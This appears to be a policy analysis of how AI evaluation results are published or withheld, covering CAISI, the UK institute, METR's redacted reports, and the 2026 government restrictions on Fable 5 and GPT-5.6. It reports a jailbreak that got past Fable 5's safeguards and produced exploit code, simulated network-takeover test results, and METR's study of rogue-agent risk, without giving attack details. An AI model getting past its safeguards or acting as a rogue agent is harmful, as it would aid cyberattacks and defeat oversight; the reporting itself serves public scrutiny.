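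If developers can block reports on their models, the public can get a false picture of the risk even if every published report is accurate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that government testers examine 100 models and find 30 of them dangerous. Developers allow publication of 90% of the reassuring reports but only 20% of the alarming ones. The public then sees 63 reassuring reports and 6 alarming ones, so about 9% of published reports are alarming, although 30% of the tested models are dangerous. Of the 31 blocked reports, 24 were alarming, so anyone who knew a model had been tested but saw no report would have good reason to worry. Most people, however, would never hear of the test. The bias can also run the other way, since a company that wants its model to look powerful might block unimpressive results.

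### The American agreements

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing unit, signed its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would receive each company's major new models before and after release. It planned to work closely with its British counterpart to give the companies feedback on possible safety improvements.

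In May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had also renegotiated its two older agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk. NIST wrote that the agreements support information-sharing, voluntary product improvements and a clear understanding "in government" of AI capabilities and international competition. It did not list informing the public among these aims. Evaluators from other agencies may join the tests, and the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts from across government, gives regular feedback. A result can therefore reach many people in government without being made public.

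NIST did not state in either announcement who decides whether to publish a result, whether a developer may read a draft first, or whether either side needs permission to mention the tests. Those terms matter because CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026 but had issued public reports on only a few. In a letter that June, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, cited two of the reports, both about models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Those models are open, so CAISI could test them without asking DeepSeek for access.

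There are innocent explanations for much of the gap, such as classified testing and the risk of revealing a company's plans for an unreleased model. But the figure of 40 can reassure people that somebody has checked these models, even though they can't tell from it what the checks found.

Industry groups liked the arrangement. A vice-president of the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, called CAISI "the right institutional home" for this work, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models*. Companies might welcome CAISI because its staff are competent, the testing is voluntary, or most of the results stay private.

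### What Britain agreed with Anthropic and OpenAI

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which runs the UK AI Security Institute, has signed memoranda with two developers. The British government has published both, so outsiders can check them for clauses about publicity.

Most of DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) is about public services, scientific research and startups. In one paragraph, the two sides agree to continue Anthropic's research with the institute on the capabilities and security risks of AI systems. The memorandum has no clause on joint statements, reviewing test results before publication, or using each other's names.

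DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) has none either. It mentions a possible "technical information sharing programme" between OpenAI and the institute, and a shared aim of "engaging the public to build trust in the technology". That aim is the closest either memorandum comes to message coordination, and it includes no agreed statement about any model.

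Both memoranda are voluntary and "without prejudice to any binding agreements", so a separate contract could still contain the rules on confidentiality or publication that the memoranda lack. Beyond testing, DSIT also hopes that OpenAI will help build data infrastructure in Britain and that Anthropic will help citizens find government information online. It might therefore prefer good news about both companies, whatever its agreements with them contain.

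### What the British institute published

The institute's public reports are better evidence of its freedom. Its April evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview had two parts. The first was a set of puzzles in which a model must break into a system to retrieve a hidden "flag". The institute averaged five runs for each model, and Mythos Preview had a 73% success rate on the hardest puzzles.

The second part used simulated networks. In one corporate attack, called The Last Ones, a model has to get from initial reconnaissance to full control of the network. The AI Security Institute told Mythos Preview to attack, gave it access to the network, and let it use up to 100 million tokens per attempt. Its performance was still improving at that limit, so an attacker who could pay for more tokens might have done better. But the test did not penalize the model for actions that would have set off security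 alerts in a real company.

The model completed the full takeover in three of ten attempts. With so few attempts, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 7% to 65%. The average number of steps completed, 22, is a steadier measure because it also includes progress made in the failed attempts.

The model failed on the other network, Cooling Tower, which simulates a site with industrial equipment. The institute warned against reading much into this failure, because the model got stuck in the ordinary office systems and never properly reached the machinery. The institute's overall conclusion was narrower than many headlines: once inside a network, the model could at least attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" by itself.

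In May the institute tested a newer version. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that this version completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and also completed Cooling Tower. The rise from three successes to six could be luck, since two equally good versions would show a gap at least that large in the newer one's favour about 18% of the time. The Cooling Tower result is more informative because no model had completed that network before.

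The institute also shortened its estimate of how quickly AI cyber capabilities were doubling. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that the estimate was eight months in November 2025 and 4.7 months by February, and that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then "substantially exceeded" the faster trend. It was unclear whether the two models marked a new trend or a single jump.

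The institute, not Anthropic, chose these tests, and it reported the failures along with the successes. But its April post did not explain how it had obtained the model or whether Anthropic had seen a draft. The institute also depends on developers for access to future models, and Anthropic reportedly refused it access to Mythos 5.1. This dependence gives it a reason to be gentle even if no contract requires it. The April results can't show whether it was gentle, because they supported what Anthropic had just announced, and a report that embarrassed the company would be a better test.

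### The halt to CAISI's reports

On June 9 The Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that Trump administration officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its reviews of AI models while agencies carried out the president's June 2 order. The sources identified Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, as one of the officials who gave the instruction, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. CAISI was to continue testing models and working with other agencies.

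The instruction reportedly came amid growing fear that people could use advanced models, including Mythos, for cyberattacks or biological weapons. White House spokeswoman Liz Huston told the Journal that carrying out the president's AI agenda was "a whole-of-government effort", which neither confirmed nor denied the instruction.

Security is a good reason to withhold some test results, such as a prompt that gets a working attack out of a model, but a weaker reason to withhold scores. The British institute had published success rates and step counts for Mythos Preview two months earlier without giving attackers a method. A halt to all reports withholds both kinds of information. Defenders of the halt could answer that even a score helps a foreign intelligence service decide which model to steal, and that officials needed time to work out what was safe to publish, though that would justify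 a short pause better than a long one.

Rivalry between offices may also have played a part, since officials taking over CAISI's work would have some reason to keep its staff quiet. People familiar with the matter told the Journal that some officials believed the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. The Journal described the order as a win for Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

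On June 26 the Office of Senator Budd (2026) sent Cairncross and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, a letter about the reported halt. Budd supported a role for the National Security Agency and noted that the order let the agency's director decide when to share assessments with developers and researchers. But he asked the White House to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible", arguing that open findings help other researchers and had alerted businesses to security flaws in DeepSeek's models. If the halt also covered reports on Chinese models, the administration was giving up some publicity that it liked, which is weak evidence that it didn't simply want to make American AI look good.

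These accounts contain no evidence that the companies asked for the halt, and OpenAI had called for a stronger CAISI only a week earlier. Still, the halt helped developers keep control of the public account of risk. News of it came out in the same week that Anthropic put Fable 5 on general sale. People who wanted to know how dangerous that model was could read Anthropic's system card, but they could no longer expect a public report from the government's main testing unit. In August the administration also kept the text of its new review framework private.

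### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Private evaluators face some of the same problems, and METR has been unusually open about them. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving METR "employee-like access". It said it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of the information would help malicious people and some was commercially sensitive. Evaluators would see more and share their evidence and conclusions.

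METR's first major question was whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from August 12 to October 29, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use the company's models for the work free of charge. Lorica (2026) pointed out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR could not freely use Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models.

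METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmarks, on which scores had been growing 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR was confident that growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration, but much less confident in its guess that AI accounted for about 80% of it.

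Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had the right to tell readers if Anthropic did so, and whether any findings depended heavily on what was missing. At the top of the report, METR wrote that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR could still state its main conclusions freely, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Anthropic said it removed the information because it "could accelerate other AI developers".

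These redactions left the report's alarming conclusion in place but removed much of the support for it, which frustrated people on both sides. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the blogger Mowshowitz took METR to be implying that it had a stronger case than it was allowed to make. That may be right, but METR also cautioned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. A sceptic could point out that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, and that investors might be pleased to hear that its research was accelerating, whether or not they could check the claim.

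METR's statements about redaction are useful partly because they change from report to report. In the spring, METR had assessed the risk of AI agents going rogue inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies could approve which non-public evidence METR disclosed but "had no editorial control", in METR's words, reproduced in Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. METR stated at the top of its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that, except where noted, no redacted information had been important to its conclusions. By comparison, the public version of the November report leaves out far more of the information that mattered.

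### Can an evaluator publish bad news?

METR had already criticised Anthropic under this kind of arrangement. In February, Anthropic argued in a risk report that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. In May, METR (2026) published a review that accepted this conclusion but found that the report did not adequately support it. Among other things, METR objected to Anthropic's reliance on a small staff survey, in which Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

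Anthropic was expected to correct its report, and METR had prepared an updated review to match. METR published both reviews and advised readers to use the original one. This deals with the problem that a developer who sees criticism early can quietly correct the text, so that the critic appears to be complaining about mistakes that aren't there.

A more serious disagreement was about how fast Anthropic's research was moving. The company's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Anthropic reaches the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI was contributing much, and AI is a plausible cause. It therefore matters a good deal whether the true multiple is just under or just over two.

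In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2." Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compared this with the private version that METR read. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate was only slightly below two, and the company added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97 times, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

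Anthropic's public sentence matched its best guess, and the company thought that guess was more likely to be too high than too low. But the sentence left out how close the estimate was to the threshold and how uncertain the company was. Commercial secrecy is not a convincing reason for the omission, because "about two, and possibly higher" would tell a rival little more than "not yet two", while telling a reader who knew about the threshold much more. Without evidence about why Anthropic chose the wording, calling this narrative management would go too far. It may have been careless drafting, though the effect on readers was the same.

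Outsiders know about the difference because METR could write about it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had not seen the unredacted November assessment, concluded from the public version that Anthropic had crossed it. So even a heavily redacted report gave an informed reader enough information to disagree with the company. On November 10, Anthropic said in an amended share filing that it had met the threshold, because of what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed.

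### Protecting secrets and selecting the story

A right to review a report protects secrets when the removed material would help an attacker or a competitor and removing it hardly changes what a reader would conclude. Readers of the public version can't check whether both conditions hold, but an evaluator who sees the removed material can. For example, Anthropic removed five passages from its public report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, but METR (2026) received a version that included them.

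The November assessment is hard to classify. Almost anything that reveals how fast a company's research is moving, and why, would be useful to its competitors. If the company is allowed to remove whatever would help competitors, it will tend to remove the most informative evidence first, even in good faith. Security redactions cause less of this problem, because readers can often judge how dangerous a model is without learning how to misuse it.

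Companies can also leave evidence out of a report without redacting anything. For the February risk report, Anthropic gave METR a separate private document with some of the evidence behind its claims. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, this included an internal review of the report and some results from monitoring for signs of acceleration. Unlike a redaction, which shows readers where something is missing, this kind of omission goes unnoticed unless an evaluator mentions it.

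Anthropic tried an unusual way of checking its August report for such gaps. It gave its model Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it whether the draft misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted anything, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The review took 24 minutes and began with a warning about the model's conflict of interest. The model could search more of the company's records than most human reviewers, but Anthropic had trained it and chosen the question.

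Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argued for publishing as much of the underlying evidence as possible, not only an evaluator's verdict. Companies could then learn from one another's safety work, and scientists outside the industry could join the debate. Readers could also judge the evaluators, making it harder for a developer to get away with hiring friendly ones. She accepted that companies' secrets would always limit what could be published. METR's own report on OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face had explained its methods but left out its prompts and code.

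A company could also show the evidence in confidence to people who are not its competitors. On November 27 Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic about the redactions in METR's report. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's UK and Ireland business, replied on December 4 that the company could not provide the redacted material because it was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that Anthropic was still assessing.

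Byrne (2026) replied the same day. He accepted that there was a case for not publishing commercial secrets, but argued that this did not rule out showing them to a parliamentary committee in confidence, and he asked for a confidential copy by December 11. His argument is stronger than White's, since MPs do not build competing AI models. Anthropic might reasonably worry about leaks, or about every other legislature asking for the same access, but White gave neither reason in the letter.

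## Government orders and requests that restrict a release

A government may force a company to withdraw an AI model because officials found something dangerous, because they distrust the developer, or because they need time to find out what the model can do. People tend to assume the first reason, but the withdrawal alone doesn't establish it. Whoever explains the restriction therefore has a lot of influence over what people think the danger is. Often the company explains first, since it has to tell customers why the service stopped.

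In June 2026 the public learned from Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the US government had restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The White House did not immediately answer questions that night, according to Semafor's *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos*. The government had still not published the directive when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* discussed it. The first detailed account of the government's reasons therefore came from Anthropic, which disagreed with them.

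### What the order of June 2 provides

President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409 ten days earlier. Section 3, as printed in the Federal Register, gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to set up the classified benchmark and threshold for designating covered frontier models, and the voluntary framework for reviewing them. The three agencies had to consult other offices, such as ONCD and NIST, on both.

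Officials may share the benchmark results with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but the order has no provision for telling the public.

Under the framework, a developer can ask whether a model still in development counts as covered, and can help officials choose the trusted partners who will get it after the government does. The order puts the government's 30 days with a model before its release to those partners, so the public could wait much longer. Some reports, including Forlini's, instead described the 30 days as coming before public release.

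The order disclaims mandatory licensing. Just Security pointed out that the president could not lawfully have created a mandatory licence this way, because the order cites no statute that would allow one. But the disclaimer covers only Section 3, and Section 5 leaves agencies' existing legal powers unchanged. The Commerce Department, which runs export controls under other laws, could therefore demand a licence for a model without contradicting the wording of the order, and it did so on June 12.

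### Ninety minutes on June 12

The events that led to the directive began at Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reconstructs them from interviews with more than half a dozen people on various sides. After Fable 5 went on sale on June 9, Amazon researchers found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, and told Anthropic. On June 11 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it on a call with White House officials about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did the same day. Jassy also told Bessent he was worried about the cyber abilities of every company's frontier models, but the directive covered only Anthropic's.

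The next day officials told Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models. A source close to the company said the first call contained no details, only a request to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. The binding directive came later, in a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that arrived at 5:21 p.m. and took effect at once. By 10 p.m. Anthropic had switched off both models.

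Lutnick required government approval before any foreign national could use the models, inside or outside the United States, and warned of civil and criminal penalties. US export rules can treat giving technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export, so the restriction covered Anthropic's foreign employees too. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone, although Lutnick had not ordered that. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, remarked that a full shutdown may also serve a political purpose. The suspension made the government's action obvious to every customer.

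### Two explanations of the same directive

David Sacks, the adviser to President Trump, gave the fullest version of the government's case in a post on X on June 13. Tom's Hardware summarised the post in *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). Unnamed officials said more to Fox Business and to Politico, and IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, quoted Politico's report. A person familiar with the matter gave another reason in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026).

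| Question | The administration's side | Anthropic's side |
|---|---|---|
| What did the jailbreak do? | It got past the guardrails separating Fable from the cyber abilities of Mythos (Sacks) | It got the model to read some code and find a few minor flaws that were already known |
| Was it serious? | Yes, because it let people operate a cyberweapon (Sacks) | No, because other public models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak |
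| Did Anthropic refuse to act? | Yes, Amodei declined to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model (Sacks) | No, it never refused to fix anything (unnamed source) |
| How did the talks go? | Officials spent hours "begging them" to cooperate (unnamed official) | Executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes (unnamed source) |
| Why impose export controls? | As a last resort (unnamed official), and partly because a China-linked group may have gained access to Mythos (unnamed source) | Because of a "misunderstanding"; the White House never mentioned Chinese access in these talks |

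Much of the table relies on anonymous sources. Even Sacks did not claim to have been on the calls. He wrote that he had talked to people inside and outside government, and introduced his account with "here is what I believe to be true".

Anthropic had the better evidence on how serious the jailbreak was, though most of it came later. Anthropic reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several less capable models found the same flaws when given the tasks in Amazon's report. Amazon had also got Fable 5 to write code showing how to exploit one flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could do that too, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models. Security experts made a similar argument in an open letter quoted by Fortune (2026), saying that AI had been producing working exploits "at superhuman levels since last year".

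But neither side had published Amazon's report, so outsiders could not repeat the comparison. Fox Business also reported a far more alarming version, in which Amazon and five other companies had found a way to unlock the stronger model's full cyber abilities. Anthropic maintained that nobody had found a jailbreak that general. It also said that testers including the US government and UK AISI had spent thousands of hours in total testing Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. The testers had either missed the jailbreak or found something like it and thought it minor, and neither side explained which.

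Anthropic's first statement was also incomplete. On June 12 the company described the findings as minor and did not mention the exploit code, which it disclosed on June 30. The omission may be innocent, since the company wrote the statement within hours of receiving the letter and thought any competent model could have produced the code. Still, readers would have wanted to know about the code, because working exploits were what had worried people about Mythos in April.

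Anthropic and the government may have been describing different requests when they disagreed about whether the company refused to act. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites Politico's report that Amodei resisted requests to pull Fable 5 voluntarily. An executive who thinks a jailbreak is trivial can decline to withdraw a product and still be willing to fix the jailbreak, but an official who thinks the jailbreak is dangerous may hear that as a refusal to act.

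The jailbreak may not have been the main reason for the controls. Herrera and Nolan cited a Washington Post report that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. The government had approved a list of 111 organisations that would get Mythos, and Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China. If that account is right, the jailbreak gave officials an opportunity to impose controls that some of them already wanted. The jailbreak was also easier to explain to the public than a dispute over a confidential customer list.

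According to Fortune, one of Axios' unnamed sources suggested that Anthropic may also have provoked the White House by bringing in Katie Moussouris, an outside security expert, to review Amazon's research. Nobody has confirmed this.

Officials could also cite Anthropic's own warnings. Semafor's report on the directive quoted Anthropic's April statement that the consequences of such abilities "could be severe", and Sacks accused the company of abandoning its usual priorities to keep a consumer product on sale. Anthropic's position was consistent, since it had said that Mythos was dangerous and that Fable's safeguards blocked access to the dangerous abilities. But after two months of telling people how dangerous the underlying model was, it had to persuade them that a hole in the safeguards did not matter much.

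### How the models came back

Lutnick first relaxed the controls on June 26, in a letter that let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5. Reddie quotes him as saying he had "determined that appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners. Fable 5, which has more safeguards than Mythos 5, stayed off the market for another five days, presumably because anyone would be able to buy it.

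The government lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and again the two sides explained the decision differently. Lutnick wrote on X that officials had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests, according to Bove. Anthropic described a technical repair, saying it had trained a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests and answers, which blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The new classifier would also block more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Because the repair was aimed at one technique, it would have been a modest remedy if officials had really believed that anyone could unlock the full abilities of Mythos.

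These explanations are compatible, unlike those of June 12. Anthropic no longer called the affair a misunderstanding, and it dropped its complaint that the directive had not followed a transparent and fair process. It now referred to "a constructive resolution" but still asked for clear rules in future. Bove pointed out that the company was preparing to list its shares, and that investors would worry about a government able to switch off its models. Anthropic therefore had a reason to be polite, whether or not officials had asked it to be.

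Anthropic also reported that CAISI's researchers had tested both its old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If this is accurate, the government's testers thought highly of safeguards that the government had just treated as a national security problem. The public learned of their assessment from Anthropic. Officials had reportedly told CAISI three weeks earlier to stop publishing reviews.

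Anthropic has promised to give government officials its threat intelligence reports, which describe how people misuse its models, before it publishes them. Officials could use the extra time to warn victims, prepare a response, or ask for changes to a report. Anthropic did not say that they could edit or delay one. The promise gives both sides a chance to coordinate their public messages, but it is not evidence that they have done so.

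### The request to OpenAI

OpenAI showed GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month before launching it. In late June, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House science office asked the company to limit the release to a small group of partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*. This time the government issued no binding order. OpenAI released the model to about 20 companies on June 26, and Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the company had not expected the government to approve each customer.

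OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) gives two reasons for limiting the release. Near the top, it says that the company was starting small at the government's request, and that such a process should not become "the long-term default". Further down, it attributes the stronger safeguards and phased release to uncertainty about misuse and a "step change in capabilities". Both reasons could be true. The government's request would suit customers who were annoyed at having to wait, while the safety concerns would appeal to readers who wanted to see a careful company.

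OpenAI's accounts of who chose the customers also differ, and its memo to staff describes a much stronger government role than its public post does. In the post, OpenAI wrote that the partners' participation "has been shared with the government". In the memo, which Cybersecurity Dive quoted from The Information, Altman wrote that the government would be "approving access customer by customer". *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them* reports that OpenAI executives told WIRED the company sent officials a list and got feedback on it.

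Officials relied on a comparison with Anthropic's Mythos model to describe the danger. A source told Axios that the government had stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" abilities. Another told CNN, in a story that Hiru News carried, that OpenAI and the administration both considered it "on par" with Mythos. OpenAI's published figures partly support this. The model's strongest version, Sol, was competitive with Mythos Preview on a test of exploit-writing while producing about a third as much text. But the company emphasised that Sol was better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out complete attacks. In tests on Chromium and Firefox, it found bugs and parts of exploits but did not build a full working attack by itself.

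The White House said very little. An official told CNN that it continued to work with AI companies on "shared approaches" to the technology's challenges, a phrase the White House had also used in April after Amodei's visit. The statement did not mention a danger or a restriction. Accounts of the government's reasons came only from unnamed sources and OpenAI.

The two sides contradicted each other more openly when the restriction ended. On July 7 a source told Axios that the administration had approved a broad launch by OpenAI after tests by CAISI and meetings with officials. A White House official replied, "No such permission is required or granted," and said that release decisions were entirely up to the companies. The official cited the disclaimer in the June 2 order.

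That was a fair summary of the order, but it described the events poorly. Tom's Hardware reported that, according to sources, Commerce Secretary Lutnick had phoned Altman to warn him not to release the model without prior approval from government agencies. Axios gave a softer account, in which Lutnick wanted to be sure that all the relevant parts of government had tested and approved the model. In both accounts, he expected government approval. Less than two weeks earlier, he had acted against a company that declined to withdraw a model.

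The White House had good reason to deny that it had approved anything, because an admission would have supported the charge that it was running a licensing system without a law behind it. OpenAI's public wording fit the White House's position, since a company can share a list of customers without asking for permission. Officials may have asked for that wording, or OpenAI may have chosen it out of caution because it needed the government's goodwill. Nobody has published a draft that would settle the question.

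### The August framework

By July, both companies and critics wanted to know the rules. Saif Khan, a technology adviser in the Biden administration, called the arrangements "opaque, almost vibes-based" in a Politico interview quoted by PYMNTS. The June order required a framework that was supposed to replace them with a regular process.

The companies that the framework would cover helped shape it. Anthropic wrote on June 30 that it had worked closely with officials for ten weeks as they developed the approach behind the order, and OpenAI wrote that it was helping to develop the framework. Neither company described what it had asked officials to include or leave out. Federal agencies usually publish a draft and the comments they receive when they write binding regulations, but they don't have to for a voluntary arrangement.

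On August 4 the White House went through the framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and some smaller companies. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* described the framework as recently completed, while Forlini described it as a draft. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement.

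The administration did not plan to publish the text, but people briefed on the meetings described parts of it to Axios:

- A covered frontier model is a closed-source one, meaning that the developer does not publish the model for others to download, with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. The framework does not clearly define either of those last two terms.
- Open models are excluded, and nothing in the framework restricts them once they are out.
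- During the review of up to 30 days, the developer keeps the model in a high-security environment, limits its own employees' access and logs who uses it.
- Officials from several offices carry out the review, with no single agency in charge.

Officials also encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release. This makes the tests more relevant to the public, because early versions can differ a lot from the final product. But officials then see a model only after the developer has planned its launch, when a delay would be expensive.

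The exclusion of open models is harder to explain. No government can recall a model once its developer has published it for download, which is an argument for reviewing open models before release. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia and an advocate of open models, had met Lutnick and Trump the week before, and Nvidia staff attended the August meetings. The timing is only weak evidence that Huang influenced the text, since others also wanted open models excluded.

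### Should the framework be secret?

The White House declined to comment to Axios and did not answer Semafor's questions about why it was keeping the framework private. Some parts of the system seem worth hiding. A developer who knew the exact tests and threshold could train a model to score just below it. A foreign intelligence agency could use the same details to learn which abilities American officials fear and which they cannot measure. A list of trusted partners would show thieves where to look for access to unreleased models, and outsiders had already got into Mythos Preview without permission in April.

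These arguments support secrecy about the tests and the partners more than secrecy about the rules. In *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) accepted that officials should classify details that could help an attacker, but objected to hiding the definition of a covered model and the criteria for judging one. The leak supports his view, because it is difficult to see how an attacker could use the phrase "state-of-the-art capabilities". If the definition is that vague, publishing it would mainly reveal how much discretion officials have.

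Londoño's main argument is that an outside evaluation should give people a second opinion on a developer's claims, which they cannot use if they don't know who gave it or by what standard. Without that information, people may suspect favouritism when the government clears a model or a grudge when it blocks one, as it did in June, and even entirely fair officials could not show that they had been fair.

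Some small developers fear that customers will prefer closed models because the government has reviewed them, according to Nolan, even if the results stay secret and the review found problems. Companies that work with open models weren't sure whether they could submit one. But the exclusion spares them a month's delay and a good deal of expense, which might help them catch up. Semafor reported that some in the industry also worried that companies outside the briefing might not volunteer for a review they knew so little about.

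Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that wants stricter federal rules, argued that the framework was supposed to protect the public and that "if only tech companies know what’s in the rulebook, it doesn’t work". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, expected the administration's approach to end up more arbitrary and burdensome than Biden's. These critics want quite different amounts of regulation, so their shared objection to secrecy probably isn't just a way of opposing testing.

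Some critics don't accept that the system is voluntary. In June the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that the order had created an involuntary licensing system, and cited the restrictions on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 as confirmation. The left-leaning Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reached a similar conclusion about the August framework. The strongest evidence for this view is Lutnick's letter of June 26, in which he wrote that a licence would "no longer be required" for certain users of Mythos 5. The licence requirement came from export law, which Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI thought was a very shaky basis for it. Because the requirement did not come from the framework, it does not prove that the framework is compulsory. But a developer deciding whether to volunteer a model would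 have to consider the possibility of another such letter.

According to Semafor, officials told the companies on August 4 that they would hold a public event later that month to promote the framework. Forlini heard only that people at the meeting had suggested a future event, perhaps for further discussion, and it is unclear whether one took place. Promoting the framework while withholding its text would come close to narrative management, because the audience would hear officials praise rules it could not read. Officials could also have used the event to explain whatever they thought was safe to release.

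## Official pressure on what companies say

Anthropic softened its tone towards the government after the June restrictions, perhaps by choice or because officials had asked it to. Officials can reward a company for statements they like, threaten it over statements they dislike, or leave it to guess what they want. This informal pressure is called jawboning. The US First Amendment limits it only when persuasion becomes coercion.

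### Where persuasion becomes coercion

The Supreme Court ruled on informal official pressure in *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). Rhode Island had created a commission to protect young people from obscene publications. The commission could not ban books or fine sellers, but it sent a wholesaler lists of objectionable titles, thanked him for his cooperation, and reminded him that it could recommend prosecutions. A police officer usually visited soon afterwards to ask what he had done. The wholesaler withdrew the books, and four publishers sued. The Court ruled for them, calling the notices "thinly veiled threats". It was enough for the publishers to show that the commission had set out to suppress the books and that the wholesaler had not really complied by choice, even if no one had been prosecuted.

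In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the National Rifle Association, a gun rights group, sued Maria Vullo, New York's chief insurance and banking regulator. Vullo had been investigating insurance policies that the NRA endorsed, some of which broke state law. According to the NRA, she told executives of the insurer Lloyd's that she would overlook other violations if they cut back their business with gun groups. She also publicly urged banks and insurers to consider the reputational risks of dealing with the NRA. The Supreme Court held unanimously that the suit could proceed. A plaintiff must plausibly claim that an official's conduct, seen in context, conveyed a threat of government action in order to punish or suppress the plaintiff's speech. Courts can consider the official's tone and authority, whether the listener took the words as a threat, and whether the official mentioned consequences. The NRA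 could sue even though some of the policies were illegal, because a regulator can use a valid case to punish an opponent's views.

The NRA won on the principle, but in 2025 an appeals court ruled that Vullo was personally immune because the law had not been clear enough in 2018.

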